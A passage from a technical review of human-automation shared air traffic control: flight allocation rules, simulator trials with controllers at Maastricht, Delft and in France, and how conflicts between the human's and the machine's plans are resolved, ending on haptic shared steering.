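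De Rooij asked fifteen Maastricht controllers, five from each of three sector groups, to judge individual flights. Each controller saw 36 frozen traffic scenes from a familiar sector. The background traffic was always the same, but each scene had one added flight with a different position or exit. The controllers first marked the other aircraft that affected how hard it would be to guide that flight to its exit, then rated the flight's complexity from 0 to 100.

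All five controllers of a sector agreed on whether to include or exclude 84–88% of the other aircraft. Most of this agreement was about aircraft to ignore, because few aircraft in a sector affect any particular flight. The controllers agreed only moderately on which aircraft were relevant. Over all the scenes, a majority marked 217 aircraft as relevant, but all five marked only 89 of them.

De Rooij then trained a classifier to predict these choices from measurements such as distance, speed and altitude. On the cases where all five controllers agreed, it found 79 of the 89 relevant aircraft and wrongly added eight. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant aircraft it found with the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.90. With the disputed cases included, the score was 0.83. The most useful measurement was how close the two aircraft would come, followed by whether their altitude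 ranges overlapped.

The ratings were much harder to predict. When de Rooij tested a second model on controllers whose ratings it hadn't been trained on, it accounted for only 16% of the variation (R² of 0.16). Flights with more relevant aircraft around them tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was moderate (Kendall's tau of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). Counting aircraft leaves out how hard each problem is to solve. One aircraft that forces the controller to turn a flight, watch it and later return it to its route may cause more work than three that the flight could avoid with a small climb. De Rooij suggests adding information about this difficulty to the model.

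An allocator may not need precise ratings, however. Controllers reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights, so a computer could take only the clearly simple ones and leave the doubtful ones to the controller. De Rooij's study didn't establish how simple a flight must be for the computer to take it. Interactions between aircraft still seem the best place to start, and *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) applies a similar idea to British airspace.

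### Sorting flights by flow or by interaction

The simplest rules apply to each flight separately. When de Rooij asked controllers which flights to automate first, most named overflights, which cross the sector with little or no change in altitude. In a 25-minute sample of traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg, only 12 of the 88 flights had no planned altitude change. Counting every flight with a change of less than 5,000 feet as an overflight raised the machine's share to 36%. Adding the regular streams of arrivals and departures at Amsterdam raised it to 51%.

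De Rooij calls this a flow-based rule. A computer can apply it as soon as a flight approaches, because the result doesn't depend on any other aircraft. Ignoring other aircraft is also the rule's weakness, because an overflight that is simple on its own may still be in the way when the controller wants another aircraft to climb.

An interaction-based rule assigns flights that might come close to each other to the same side. De Rooij simulated every flight in the sample twice, once along its planned route and once along the most direct one, and ignored any conflicts that arose. If two aircraft would come within ten nautical miles of each other, twice the legal minimum, De Rooij assigned both to the controller or both to the machine. The groups were balanced so each side had about half the flights.

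A small example shows the difference between the rules. Flights A, C and E are overflights, while B, D and F have to change altitude. A interacts with B, B with C, and D with E. F doesn't interact with any other flight.

| Rule | Person | Machine | Mixed pairs | What the machine must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflights go to the machine | B, D, F | A, C, E | 3 | Handle level flights |
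| Flights with two or more interactions go to the person | B | A, C, D, E, F | 2 | Change altitudes and keep D and E apart |
| Interacting flights stay together | A, B, C | D, E, F | 0 | Change altitudes and keep D and E apart |
| Flights with any interaction go to the person | A, B, C, D, E | F | 0 | Change the altitude of one isolated flight |

The machine needs the least capability if it handles the overflights, but then every interaction involves both the person and the machine. Giving A, B and C to the person and D, E and F to the machine removes all the mixed pairs and still divides the flights equally. This requires a more capable machine, because it has to change the altitudes of D and F and keep D from coming too close to E. If it can't, the only other way in the table to avoid mixed pairs is to give it a single flight.

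Sorting flights by complexity doesn't necessarily reduce interference. In the second row, the person gets B, the most complex flight, which seems to fit what Maastricht wants, but the machine gets both of the flights that make B complex.

The flights can be drawn as points, with a line joining any two that interact. A mixed pair is a line between a flight given to the person and one given to the machine, so an allocation avoids mixed pairs only if it keeps each connected group on one side. Here the groups are A–B–C, D–E and F. If C also interacted with D, the first five flights would form a single chain, and an equal split would leave at least one mixed pair. In dense traffic, most flights may belong to one large group, and any rule that avoids mixed pairs must then give that whole group to one side.

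The controllers in de Rooij's final experiment preferred the interaction-based rule. But de Rooij had allocated the flights in advance, knowing the whole traffic sample. In daily operation, an allocator has to assign each flight when it arrives, without being sure which flights will follow or what will happen to those already there.

### The 2026 Delft allocator

Verkade (2026), in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, built an allocator that works on arriving flights. Sixty seconds before an aircraft enters the sector, the program takes these steps:

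1. It counts the aircraft that could come near the new flight, using a filter that Kumbhar and colleagues had developed from the way controllers look for conflicts. The altitude ranges have to overlap, and the two aircraft have to pass within 12 nautical miles of each other. The program makes one count for the planned route and one for a direct route to the exit, and uses the lower.
2. If the count is five or more, it provisionally classifies the flight as complex and assigns it to the person. Otherwise, the flight is basic and provisionally goes to the machine.
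3. It checks whether the person and the machine each have at least 25% of the flights in the sector. If only one of them has less, that one gets the new flight, whatever its complexity. If both have less, complexity decides.
4. It checks for mixed pairs. If more than 70% of the aircraft near a basic flight belong to the person, the flight goes to the person. If more than 70% of those near a complex flight belong to the machine, it goes to the machine.
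5. If neither check applies, the provisional assignment stands.

Suppose a new flight has four aircraft near it, three of them the controller's. Having only four neighbours makes the flight basic, but the controller gets it because 75% of those neighbours are the controller's. If another flight has eight aircraft near it, six of them the machine's, the machine gets it for the same reason, even though the flight is complex.

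Verkade chose the thresholds to test how much the allocation changed when each one was stricter or looser, not to get the best performance. The test used 51 simulation runs without a controller. When complexity was the only criterion, the person got the more complex flights. Verkade also examined a version that lowered the 70% threshold to 50% to reduce mixed pairs. It made 57% of its assignments for that purpose, but the new flights generally had more mixed interactions than under the complexity rule.

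Verkade's explanation is that 18 of the 70 aircraft had exactly half their neighbours on each side, so either choice would have produced the same number of mixed pairs. More generally, a program that places one flight at a time can't undo an earlier split. Once two neighbouring flights are on different sides, any later flight that interacts with both will form a mixed pair with one of them.

The largest flaw is that the allocator and the automation don't exchange information, so no step checks whether the machine can handle a flight. Verkade's automated controller could resolve conflicts only by changing altitudes. In 57 cases across the 51 runs, two aircraft came too close or set off an alert. All but six cases involved one of the person's flights and one of the machine's. That number is probably too high, since nobody was steering the person's flights, but most of the cases arose shortly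 after a flight went to the machine, when the aircraft needed to manoeuvre at once and the machine had no suitable altitude for it.

Verkade recommends assigning flights earlier and first checking whether the automation can find a solution. If it can't, the flight should go to the person regardless of the other criteria. SPECTRA had such a check thirty years earlier, because SAINTEX marked the conflicts it could solve before anyone could transfer them. The new allocator lacked this check but took account of mixed pairs, which the old one did not, and a usable allocator needs to do both.

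### Which mistake is worse?

An allocator will sometimes give the person a simple flight or the machine a complex one. De Rooij considers the first mistake a smaller nuisance, which seems right. A simple flight adds little work for the person, but if the machine can't handle a flight, someone who hasn't been following it may have to take over at short notice.

A simple calculation shows how cautious the allocator should be. Let *p* be the probability that a flight is complex, *K* the cost of giving a complex flight to the machine, and *k* the cost of giving a simple one to the person. The machine should get the flight only if *pK* is less than (1 − *p*)*k*, which means

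*p* < *k*/(*k* + *K*).

If giving the machine a complex flight is nine times as bad as giving a person a simple one, the allocator should give the machine only flights with less than a 10% chance of being complex. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%.

The result depends on how well the machine detects situations it can't handle. *K* is much smaller if the machine can warn the controller ten minutes ahead than if the controller finds out from a collision alert. However, with a limit as cautious as 1% and a model that predicts complexity as poorly as de Rooij's, the machine might get very few flights, and the parallel system may then save the controller no time.

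Tuning the allocator to each controller might reduce how many allocations that controller considers wrong. De Rooij advises against it, because flights would then move between controller and machine whenever a new controller took over. The machine would also have to handle a wider range of flights than those all controllers consider simple.

### When should a flight change hands?

A flight's complexity changes as the flight crosses the sector. A departure may have to climb past several other aircraft and then cruise undisturbed for fifteen minutes. In both de Rooij's first experiment and Verkade's, controllers often did the difficult part themselves and then gave the flight to the machine. De Rooij suggests that an allocator could likewise reassign a flight when its complexity crosses a threshold. The threshold could also depend on the controller's condition, measured by brain activity or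 performance, so that the machine takes more flights when the controller is struggling.

Verkade's allocator recalculates every ten seconds but doesn't move a flight after its first assignment. If the other side now seems more suitable, a star appears beside the flight's callsign, and the controller can act on it or ignore it. Leaving the decision to the controller prevents flights from switching back and forth when the count of nearby aircraft moves between four and five. An allocator that moved flights automatically would need some other protection, such as two thresholds. It could give a flight to the machine when the count falls below three and return it to the controller only when the count rises above six.

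Giving a flight to the machine is easier for the controller than taking one back. A controller who has solved a flight's problems before giving it away can mostly stop thinking about it, but one who gets a flight back has to find out where it is going, what the machine has told it to do and which aircraft are near it. An allocator should therefore have a much higher threshold for returning flights than for taking them, and should return them well before they need a decision.

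The timing of the first assignment involves a similar trade-off. The two controllers who tried Verkade's allocator found an assignment sixty seconds before entry too late, because they wanted to plan ahead. But an assignment made ten minutes before entry depends on a prediction that any clearance issued in the meantime can invalidate.

### How much work does the person need to keep?

If the machine improves, it could eventually take nearly all the flights. De Rooij argues that the controller should keep a minimum share, to prevent boredom and loss of skill. Nobody has measured that minimum. The equal split in de Rooij's final experiment was only a starting point, and Verkade's 25% was a value for testing.

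A minimum share also reduces the benefit of the machine. If there aren't enough complex flights, the controller has to take simple ones that the machine could have handled. De Rooij suggests instead giving the controller a larger airspace, which would contain a larger number of complex flights. But controllers are trained and licensed for particular sectors. A larger area also raises the chance of two emergencies at once, so the total number of flights needs an upper limit too.

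Setting a minimum share of flights for the controller can also fail. Controllers who tried Verkade's allocator handed flights over to the machine once they had solved the hard parts. This pushed their share below 25%, so the allocator sent them new flights regardless of complexity. They could then pass the simple ones to the machine, which meant they were allocating flights themselves. Verkade suggests measuring the controller's work by the complexity of the flights or the number of clearances they need.

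Even that would measure only whether the controller is busy enough now, while skill depends on what the controller has practised over weeks and months. A controller who handles a quarter of the flights, all of them quiet overflights, would meet Verkade's minimum every day but hardly ever resolve a conflict. To preserve skill, the allocator would have to record the kinds of problems each controller has solved recently and sometimes assign a flight because the controller needs the practice.

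## What happened when air traffic controllers worked beside an automated controller?

Professional controllers have shared traffic with a machine in a handful of simulator trials. Five of these trials had 37 participants in total, or fewer if anyone took part in more than one.

| Trial | Reported by | Participants | Who decided which side handled what? | Any runs without the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
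| First SPECTRA trial | Lemoine and colleagues | 9 controllers | The controller in one run, a computer in another | Yes |
| Second SPECTRA trial | Lemoine and colleagues | 3 pairs | The coordinating controller, with or without a computer's proposal | Yes |
| First Delft trial | *Flight-Based Control Allocation* | 6 controllers | The controller, who also saw suggestions | No |
| Second Delft trial | de Rooij | 14 controllers | The researchers, in advance | No |
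| 2026 Delft trial | Verkade | 2 controllers | A computer, though the controller could change its choice | No |

Only the French trials included runs without the automated controller. The Delft trials compared ways of sharing traffic, so they don't show whether a human controller does better with an automated one than without it.

### The French trials of the 1990s

The first SPECTRA trial used an imaginary sector with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour. Lemoine and colleagues deliberately made the traffic heavy enough to overload a controller, with about twenty conflicts. Nine qualified controllers practised for two hours and then worked three runs, each with different traffic. They had no help in one run, passed conflicts to SAINTEX themselves in another, and had a computer pass conflicts to SAINTEX for them in the third.

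Eight of the nine controllers found the run without help the most demanding. Of the other two runs, four controllers had a lower workload when the computer allocated the conflicts, and four when they allocated them themselves.

To measure safety, Lemoine and colleagues divided the number of near misses by the number of conflicts. This ratio was highest when controllers worked without help and seemed to be lowest when the computer allocated the conflicts, even though the controllers had practised only the other mode. Fuel consumption was also higher without help.

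The more conflicts SAINTEX handled, the fewer near misses there were per conflict. The trial suggests that a controller and SAINTEX together did better than a controller alone in very heavy traffic, but it doesn't show that the relief made controllers better at solving the conflicts they kept. Suppose a controller working alone lets 5 of 20 conflicts become near misses, a ratio of 0.25. If SAINTEX then takes 8 of the 20 and solves them all, and the controller still fails on a quarter of the other 12, there are 3 near misses and the ratio falls to 0.15.

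The second trial took place at France's East En-Route Control Centre with three pairs of controllers. Lemoine and colleagues merged nine of the centre's sectors into one and sent about sixty aircraft an hour through it, in scenarios built from pieces of real traffic. Each pair worked once without help, once with the coordinating controller allocating conflicts, and once with the program PLAF making allocations that the coordinating controller could change. The order varied between pairs.

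The executive controllers gave about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX. They said this reduced their workload and let them concentrate on the harder conflicts. But they kept checking what SAINTEX did, as they did with their other automatic systems, and this monitoring probably offset some of the reduction in workload.

All the executive controllers preferred to have the coordinating controller allocate the conflicts. Controllers had disliked the computer's fixed allocations in the first trial, but they accepted PLAF's allocations, which a colleague could correct. They probably trusted the colleague more than PLAF, since only one in three executive controllers looked at PLAF's screen.

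Even so, the controllers did not want SAINTEX at work. They called it useless in the traffic of the time, because there were so few conflicts that handing any over would have left a controller underloaded. They also said it could not be used in practice, because it ignored the weather, military zones, aircraft breakdowns and the behaviour of pilots. Its solutions made aircraft burn more fuel and take more time than the controllers thought necessary. The coordinating controllers wanted to be able to change its strategy or the timing of its orders. A later system, AMANDA, let controllers choose the strategy.

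The simulator also suited SAINTEX better than it suited people. SAINTEX could work only with straight routes, so each route had no more than two beacons. Controllers normally found conflicts by arranging their paper strips and noticing that two aircraft would pass over the same beacon at the same time, but they couldn't do this with the simplified routes. They also no longer overheard conversations with pilots and neighbouring sectors, which had helped them remember the traffic. The simulator may therefore have created some of the difficulty that SAINTEX relieved.

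These findings come from questionnaires. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc and Lemoine later studied the cognitive side of the question in *Cognitive Evaluation of Human-Human and Human-Machine Cooperation Modes in Air Traffic Control* (1998).

### When controllers choose their own flights

In the first Delft trial, six Maastricht controllers each looked after two merged sectors above the Netherlands and part of Germany. Over 95 minutes, 104 flights passed through, an average of 21 at a time. Each approaching flight's colour showed the suggested handler, green for the controller and blue for the machine. The controller could ignore the suggestion and could reassign the flight later.

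Each of the six controllers received a different set of suggestions. For example, one was to leave the overflights to the machine, and another was to keep them and give the machine everything else. Because only one person received each scheme, *Flight-Based Control Allocation* can't separate the effect of a scheme from that controller's habits.

Most controllers ignored the suggestions. At any time, they left at least half of the flights in the sectors to the machine, and sometimes all of them. Only one controller tried to follow the colours, after realising that the machine had an entire sector. This controller also handed over flights that crossed into that sector, because a single manual flight among automated ones was hard to handle.

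The controllers held flights for 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances, about three and a half times as many per minute of flight time as the machine. Of the flights that changed hands, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller, often just long enough to receive a shortcut.

Part of that 51% arose because the machine could neither turn an aircraft nor send it directly to its exit, so a person had to issue every such clearance. Both the controllers and the machine could change altitudes, and the controllers' share of those clearances was only 30%. The controllers said they would have given the machine more flights if it had been able to issue shortcuts.

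Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings did not fall as the machine's share of the flights rose. This would make sense if controllers handed over flights that needed hardly any work and kept the more demanding parts of the job. The ratings were also low from the start, because the traffic was fairly light and nobody had to talk to pilots. One controller's ratings never rose above 24, so the machine had little workload to relieve. In the final questionnaire, however, the controllers said that the automation had improved their workload overall. There was no run with the same traffic and no machine, so there is no way to tell which measure is right.

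All six controllers said they paid less attention to the blue flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. The colour may have encouraged this, because on Maastricht's real screens blue marks flights in a controller's area that someone else is handling. During the trial, one controller received a short-term conflict alert, a last-minute warning that two aircraft are about to come too close. One aircraft was the controller's own, and the other was the machine's, which had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft". This is the kind of mistake to expect when people stop watching part of the traffic, but there was only one such alert, and the controllers avoided the other conflicts between their own flights and the machine's in good time.

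The controllers trusted automation highly in general, but after a short training session they had very little trust in this machine. Their trust had largely recovered by the end, mainly because they had seen it perform well. However, the researchers had programmed it to be "perfect" in a simulation with no wind, where every pilot obeyed at once, so controllers might lose that trust on a day of thunderstorms.

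Only one of the six controllers called the collaboration teamwork. That controller had left nearly the whole airspace to the machine for the first hour, then began steering flights by hand as a "test of the automation". *Flight-Based Control Allocation* suggests that the test may have been a sign of boredom. The other five had some reason not to call it teamwork, since the machine displayed the clearances it had issued but not what it would do next. Several controllers took flights back just before a descent to avoid surprises.

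### Two fixed allocations

De Rooij designed the second trial to compare two ways of allocating flights, and this time nobody could change an allocation. Fourteen controllers licensed for the airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. One run used the flow-based rule, which gave the machine the overflights and the Amsterdam streams. The other used the interaction-based rule, which kept interacting flights together under either the controller or the machine. Seven controllers started with each rule.

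The trial used traffic recorded on a Saturday in September 2023, when four pairs of controllers had shared the area. In the trial, one controller and the machine shared all 25 to 35 flights. A single controller may normally handle up to 20 flights in such a large merged area, or 24 at short peaks, so giving the machine half the flights was meant to keep the controller's load manageable.

This machine could give shortcuts. It flagged mixed conflicts up to eight minutes ahead but left the controller to solve them. Controllers couldn't give orders to the machine's aircraft, so they had to move their own, even when the machine could have solved the problem by starting a descent earlier. Several controllers would have liked to "nudge" the machine.

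Nine of the fourteen participants preferred the interaction-based rule, two preferred the flow-based one and three had no preference. Five strongly disliked the flow-based rule, but nobody felt that way about the interaction-based one.

The controllers had a tool that predicts how close two aircraft will come, and they used it on about 18 pairs of flights under either rule. Under the flow-based rule, most of these pairs were mixed. Under the interaction-based rule, controllers checked significantly fewer mixed pairs and more pairs in which both flights were their own, which is the trial's clearest result. The interaction-based rule therefore let them use more of their checks on conflicts they could solve however they thought best.

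Eight controllers received one short-term conflict alert each, all under the flow-based rule. These alerts are hard to interpret as evidence against the rule because most came from a single fault in the machine. It brought arrivals for Amsterdam down late, into the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. An agreement with the neighbouring sector requires these arrivals to reach 25,000 feet ten miles before a certain point near the Dutch border, but the machine's target was to reach that altitude at the point itself. The other six controllers avoided the conflict, which would not have arisen in real operations. A machine programmed to follow the agreement might have produced few alerts or none under either rule.

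#### Did the better allocation reduce workload?

The controllers rated their workload every five minutes. Their ratings differed significantly between the two rules only in the last five minutes, when they found the flow-based rule more demanding. The effect was large (Cohen's *d* of 0.93, meaning the gap was nearly as wide as the typical spread of the differences). But in those minutes, a group of flights from London entered the area and had to climb, so the flow-based rule gave them all to the controller. This raised the controllers' share of flights to 63%, compared with 46% under the interaction-based rule.

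Learning also affected the results. The difference came entirely from the controllers who had worked with the flow-based rule first, when the machine was still new to them. In the questionnaire, everyone who reported a lower workload with the flow-based rule had used it second. De Rooij accepts the predicted reduction in workload only conditionally, and even that may be too generous, because the trial can't separate the effect of better allocation from the effects of fewer flights and more practice.

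In the first twenty minutes, when the shares were nearly equal, controllers issued more altitude clearances under the interaction-based rule, which they preferred, than under the other rule (an average of 41 versus 33). De Rooij suspects that experienced controllers find such clearances almost effortless, but that dealing with an unfamiliar machine tires them. If so, a designer who counts the clearances the machine takes over could badly misjudge how much it helps.

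#### Where the controllers looked

An eye tracker recorded where the controllers looked. De Rooij compared the areas of the screen that drew the most attention with the areas where each side's flights were densest. The comparison used the Jaccard index, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Under the interaction-based rule, the controllers' attention matched their own flights more closely than the machine's. Under the flow-based rule, the difference was smaller, and at times their attention matched the machine's flights better.

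Flights and their labels often overlapped on the screen, so de Rooij couldn't tell how often anyone looked at a particular aircraft. Still, the pattern fits the checks on pairs of flights, and it has the same drawback as in the first trial. A controller who doesn't need to watch the machine's flights saves attention but will take longer to notice if one of them becomes a problem.

#### Shorter routes

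The aircraft flew almost the same total distance under both rules, about 13,400 nautical miles. The total was lower with the interaction-based rule for nine controllers, by 4 miles on average, and higher for five, by 3 miles, but these differences are far too small to matter.

De Rooij compared how far each of 80 flights flew in the two runs, counting each flight once for every controller and ignoring differences of less than half a mile. Among the flights that controllers handled in both runs, 36 took a shorter route under the interaction-based rule and 15 under the flow-based one. Among those that a controller handled in one run and the machine in the other, 109 flew further under the controller and 18 flew further under the machine. The machine often turned aircraft towards their exits sooner, but some of its advantage arose because controllers had to send aircraft on detours around Amsterdam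 arrivals that the machine had left too high.

Afterwards, the controllers still disagreed about whether the machine was reliable. One had "a lot of trust" in how it handled conflicts among its own flights, but felt that it often ignored the controller's flights. Another completely rejected the idea of working live traffic alongside artificial intelligence. They had trained with the machine for only ten minutes, so their opinions are weak evidence of how they would feel after a month. De Rooij recommends training over several days, with different traffic in each run.

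### An allocator that controllers kept correcting

Verkade had two Maastricht controllers try the new allocator in a 25-minute simulation with 70 flights. Each used two versions, one that allocated flights based only on complexity and one that was also designed to reduce mixed pairs. Both controllers could reassign flights at any time, and often did.

The table leaves out flights that the controller had already accepted before the allocator made its choice.

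| Controller and version | Flights assigned to the machine | Of these, taken back | Flights assigned to the controller | Of these, given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller, complexity only | 30 | 12 (40%) | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| First controller, fewer mixed pairs | 16 | 4 (25%) | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| Second controller, complexity only | 39 | 24 (62%) | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| Second controller, fewer mixed pairs | 23 | 11 (48%) | 38 | 22 (58%) |

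A controller who gives away a flight after solving its problems may have agreed with the original assignment, so the last column is weak evidence about the allocator. Flights that controllers took back are better evidence of disagreement. In three of the four runs, controllers took back every such flight within 80 seconds. The traffic could hardly have changed much in that time, so they seem to have thought these assignments wrong from the start.

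Both controllers took back a smaller share of flights from the version that tried to reduce mixed pairs. The second controller still preferred the complexity version, whose choices were easier to understand, but said the other version made it easier to organise the work. The first controller disliked both versions. A simulator crash cut four minutes from one of the first controller's runs. Two controllers are too few to show which version is better.

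The worst problem, which had nothing to do with either rule, was that the allocator took flights from controllers who had already accepted them. Controllers often accept a flight early so that they can plan for it, but the allocator still assigned each flight sixty seconds before it entered the sector. It gave the machine 21 flights that controllers were already handling, which Verkade calls "stolen". The first controller lost fifteen of them and had to keep abandoning plans when the machine followed a different one.

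One of these flights nearly caused a collision. The first controller had accepted it early and told it to descend. The allocator then gave it to the machine, which turned it directly towards its exit and into the path of a climbing aircraft that the controller was handling. Levelling off either aircraft would have solved the problem, but neither the controller nor the machine did so. The two aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other at the same altitude, where the minimum separation is five, and stayed too close for almost a minute.

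The controller had been told to solve mixed conflicts and had received an alert. Verkade suggests that the controller may have been waiting to see what the machine would do. Waiting would be reasonable in a simulator, which makes the case weaker evidence about real traffic. But the machine tried to avoid the controller's flights when it gave its own orders, so a person could easily have expected it to act. The machine also had no way to signal that it couldn't solve the problem.

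Neither controller trusted the allocator or the machine. The first tried to impose a personal plan on the traffic and found the work exhausting, while the second adapted to the machine's choices and found it easier. Both reported a lower workload in their second run, whichever version of the allocator they used, so practice probably affected workload more than the version did.

#### Did the controllers want a parallel system at all?

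As in the first Delft trial, both controllers gave flights away once the difficult part was done. Verkade thinks this suggests that function-based automation might suit the controllers better than allocating whole flights.

This is a serious objection to the whole approach, but the machines' limitations offer another explanation for the behaviour. Neither machine could turn an aircraft to avoid a conflict, and the first couldn't give shortcuts either, so controllers had to keep the difficult parts. Once they were satisfied that little could go wrong with a particular flight, they gave the machine the rest of it, and the machine then acted without their approval. Function-based automation would instead perform the same step for every flight. The work was still parallel, but it was divided partway through a flight rather than at the sector's boundary.

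To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the trial with a machine that can do everything a controller can. If controllers still kept the hard part of nearly every flight, the case for allocating whole flights would look much weaker.

### From simulators towards the control room

Researchers have also tested ways of dividing flights between people. In flight-centric air traffic control, a controller looks after particular aircraft across a large area while colleagues handle others in the same space. The idea dates from a 2001 proposal for airspace without sectors, and Finck's *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* describes work on it at the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere. Merging six sectors would put 60 to 90 aircraft on every screen, although each controller might handle only 10 to 15. The screen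 therefore has to hide the aircraft that don't affect the controller's own.

The two aircraft in a conflict can then have different controllers. A program compares the conflict's geometry and the fuel, distance and time that each solution would take. It makes the controller of the aircraft that would lose less responsible for solving the conflict, and the other controller only watches. In tests with ordinary two-person teams and better support tools, the concept was workable and saved fuel and money. This suggests that controllers can share airspace flight by flight, which is encouraging for a parallel system. But the controllers in those tests were all people with similar training, who could talk to each other if something looked odd.

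Finck's route from there to a digital controller has three stages. First, the usual two controllers get better tools. Next, a single controller uses those tools to do both jobs. Finally, a digital controller joins that person and handles simple tasks by itself, showing each decision on the person's screen. It would begin by monitoring level flights with no conflicts. According to Finck, flight-centric control has already met the requirements of the first stage, and the reduction in workload has made the second feasible.

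The European project CODA took up the idea behind SPECTRA's implicit mode. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a system that estimates a controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance from brain activity, and predicts them from the upcoming traffic. It then proposes flights for an AI assistant to handle. At a low level of autonomy, the controller must approve each proposal. At a high level, the system assigns the flights itself, and the controller can take them back.

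Four controllers tested CODA in Madrid in March 2025. They spoke to simulated pilots by voice, which the SPECTRA and Delft trials had left out. Bonelli reports better vigilance and awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they monitored the AI's aircraft. CODA also did not measurably increase the number of flights the airspace could handle.

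Four people are too few to establish most of these effects, but the workload result is similar to those of earlier trials. The French controllers had also kept checking SAINTEX, and workload ratings in the first Delft trial didn't fall as the machine took more flights. CODA's predictions were reasonably good for workload and fatigue but less accurate for stress and vigilance, so a system that assigns flights using all four would sometimes act on a poor forecast. The project was at level 2 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, far from daily use.

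Maastricht's ARGOS has the most definite plan for real traffic. In January 2026, Verkade said the centre was researching and developing it. In the third and last planned stage, ARGOS would handle basic traffic without supervision and be solely responsible for it, though it could signal that a person was needed. For aircraft without a data link, it would still only give advice.

The machines in the Delft trials were not ready for that third stage. They all left mixed conflicts to the controller, who therefore had to monitor flights that the machine was supposed to handle alone.

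## What happens when both act on the same thing?

Leaving every mixed conflict to the controller is one way to manage interference. Interference is central to the definition of cooperation that the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc gave in 1996 and the French engineers used. Guiost and colleagues explain that it can be positive, if the machine descends one of its flights and so frees an altitude the controller needs, or negative, if the two get in each other's way. Hoc allowed that the two sides may manage interference unequally, as they did in the Delft trials.

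How often a person and a machine interfere with each other depends on what they control. An air traffic controller and a machine that handle separate aircraft affect each other only when those aircraft come close, whereas a driver and an automatic steering system that turn the same wheel affect each other all the time.

### Two aircraft

Suppose a controller is directing one aircraft and a machine is directing another, and the two are flying towards each other at 35,000 feet. Both detect the conflict and instruct their own aircraft to climb to 36,000 feet, so the aircraft are still in conflict, a thousand feet higher. If both then send their aircraft back down, the conflict returns to 35,000 feet. Engineers call this oscillation, and it also happens when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

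This happens only when the person and the machine react in the same way, at about the same time, and before either can see what the other has done. Delays make the last condition easy to meet. The controllers in de Rooij's second trial, for example, were used to waiting up to a minute for an aircraft to carry out a clearance. A screen that shows the machine's clearances as it sends them lets the controller find out sooner, but only if the controller looks in time.

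Random choices could break the pattern. Suppose each side has an even chance of moving its aircraft in each round. Exactly one side moves in half of all rounds, which solves the conflict. If a round takes a minute, the chance that the conflict remains after five minutes is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. That is far too high for air traffic control, so the two sides need a rule about who moves.

Without a clear rule, both may also wait, which may explain the near-collision in Verkade's simulation.

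The machines in the Delft trials never tried to solve mixed conflicts, so oscillation couldn't arise over them. De Rooij didn't want the machine to "fight" for a solution when it had no way to detect what the controller intended. Controllers' intentions vary. In one mixed conflict with an arrival for Amsterdam, only three of the fourteen controllers turned their aircraft left to pass behind it. A plan that assumed the majority's choice would have been wrong about those three.

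The table compares three possible rules in two invented conflicts. In each conflict, one aircraft is already at the altitude where it will leave the sector, and the other still has to climb or descend.

| Rule | The machine's flight still has to descend | The controller's flight still has to climb | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person always resolves | Controller diverts a level flight | Controller delays the climb | The person has to watch the machine's flights |
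| The machine always gives way | Machine changes the time of its descent | Machine moves a level flight off its altitude | The machine may have no solution |
| The less affected flight moves | Machine changes the time of its descent | Controller delays the climb | Both sides must agree on which flight that is |

Having the person resolve every conflict is the easiest rule to build, but it wastes effort in the first conflict, where the machine could solve the problem by descending a little earlier. Having the machine always give way wastes effort when the person has the easier solution. It also requires a very capable machine and a controller who trusts it enough to leave the conflict alone. If the controller moves the other aircraft just to be safe, the controller and the machine may still oscillate.

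Moving the less affected flight causes less disruption in both cases. Researchers on flight-centric control use this rule between two human controllers, and de Rooij suggests that a similar rule could work with a machine if it also accounts for what the machine can do. One program would have to choose for both sides, because if each side calculated separately from slightly different forecasts, both might move their flights or neither might.

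De Rooij recommends that the machine solve a mixed conflict by itself when the solution is straightforward, such as when its own flight still has to climb or descend and the controller's is already at its exit altitude. In less obvious cases, the controller should be able to ask the machine to solve it. One controller also proposed colouring each conflicting pair on the screen to show who has to act. De Rooij's rule seems the best of those available, but nobody has tested it with controllers, and it depends on the machine recognising which cases are straightforward.

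Another way to prevent clashes between plans is to leave strategy to people, as AMANDA did. Controllers working with SPECTRA had sometimes found that their strategy for a conflict clashed with the machine's. When Guiost and colleagues tested AMANDA, the conflict alert never went off, even with twice the real traffic. But the machine can't begin until a person has chosen a strategy, so the system loses most of the independence that makes it parallel.

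### One steering wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a person and a machine apply force to the same control, and each can sense the other's force. *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers* (Mulder and Abbink, 2011) describes the version used in cars, where a motor guides the driver through forces on the steering wheel, which the driver can follow or resist. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) treats the driver and the machine as two controllers in a single feedback loop. Each responds to the road and to the other's force, and if their goals are incompatible, their forces conflict.

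A simple model shows who wins. Treat the driver's arms and the machine's motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards the angle that its owner wants. If the driver wants angle *θ*h and pulls with stiffness *K*h, and the machine wants *θ*m and pulls with stiffness *K*m, the wheel settles at

*θ* = (*K*h*θ*h + *K*m*θ*m)/(*K*h + *K*m).

Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees left and the machine is set to turn it 10 degrees right. If both hold the wheel equally stiffly, it stays in the middle. If the driver holds it four times as stiffly as the machine does, it turns 6 degrees left, ignoring the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre. The driver can therefore take more control within a moment, without finding a switch, but has to keep pushing against the motor for as long as the two target angles differ.

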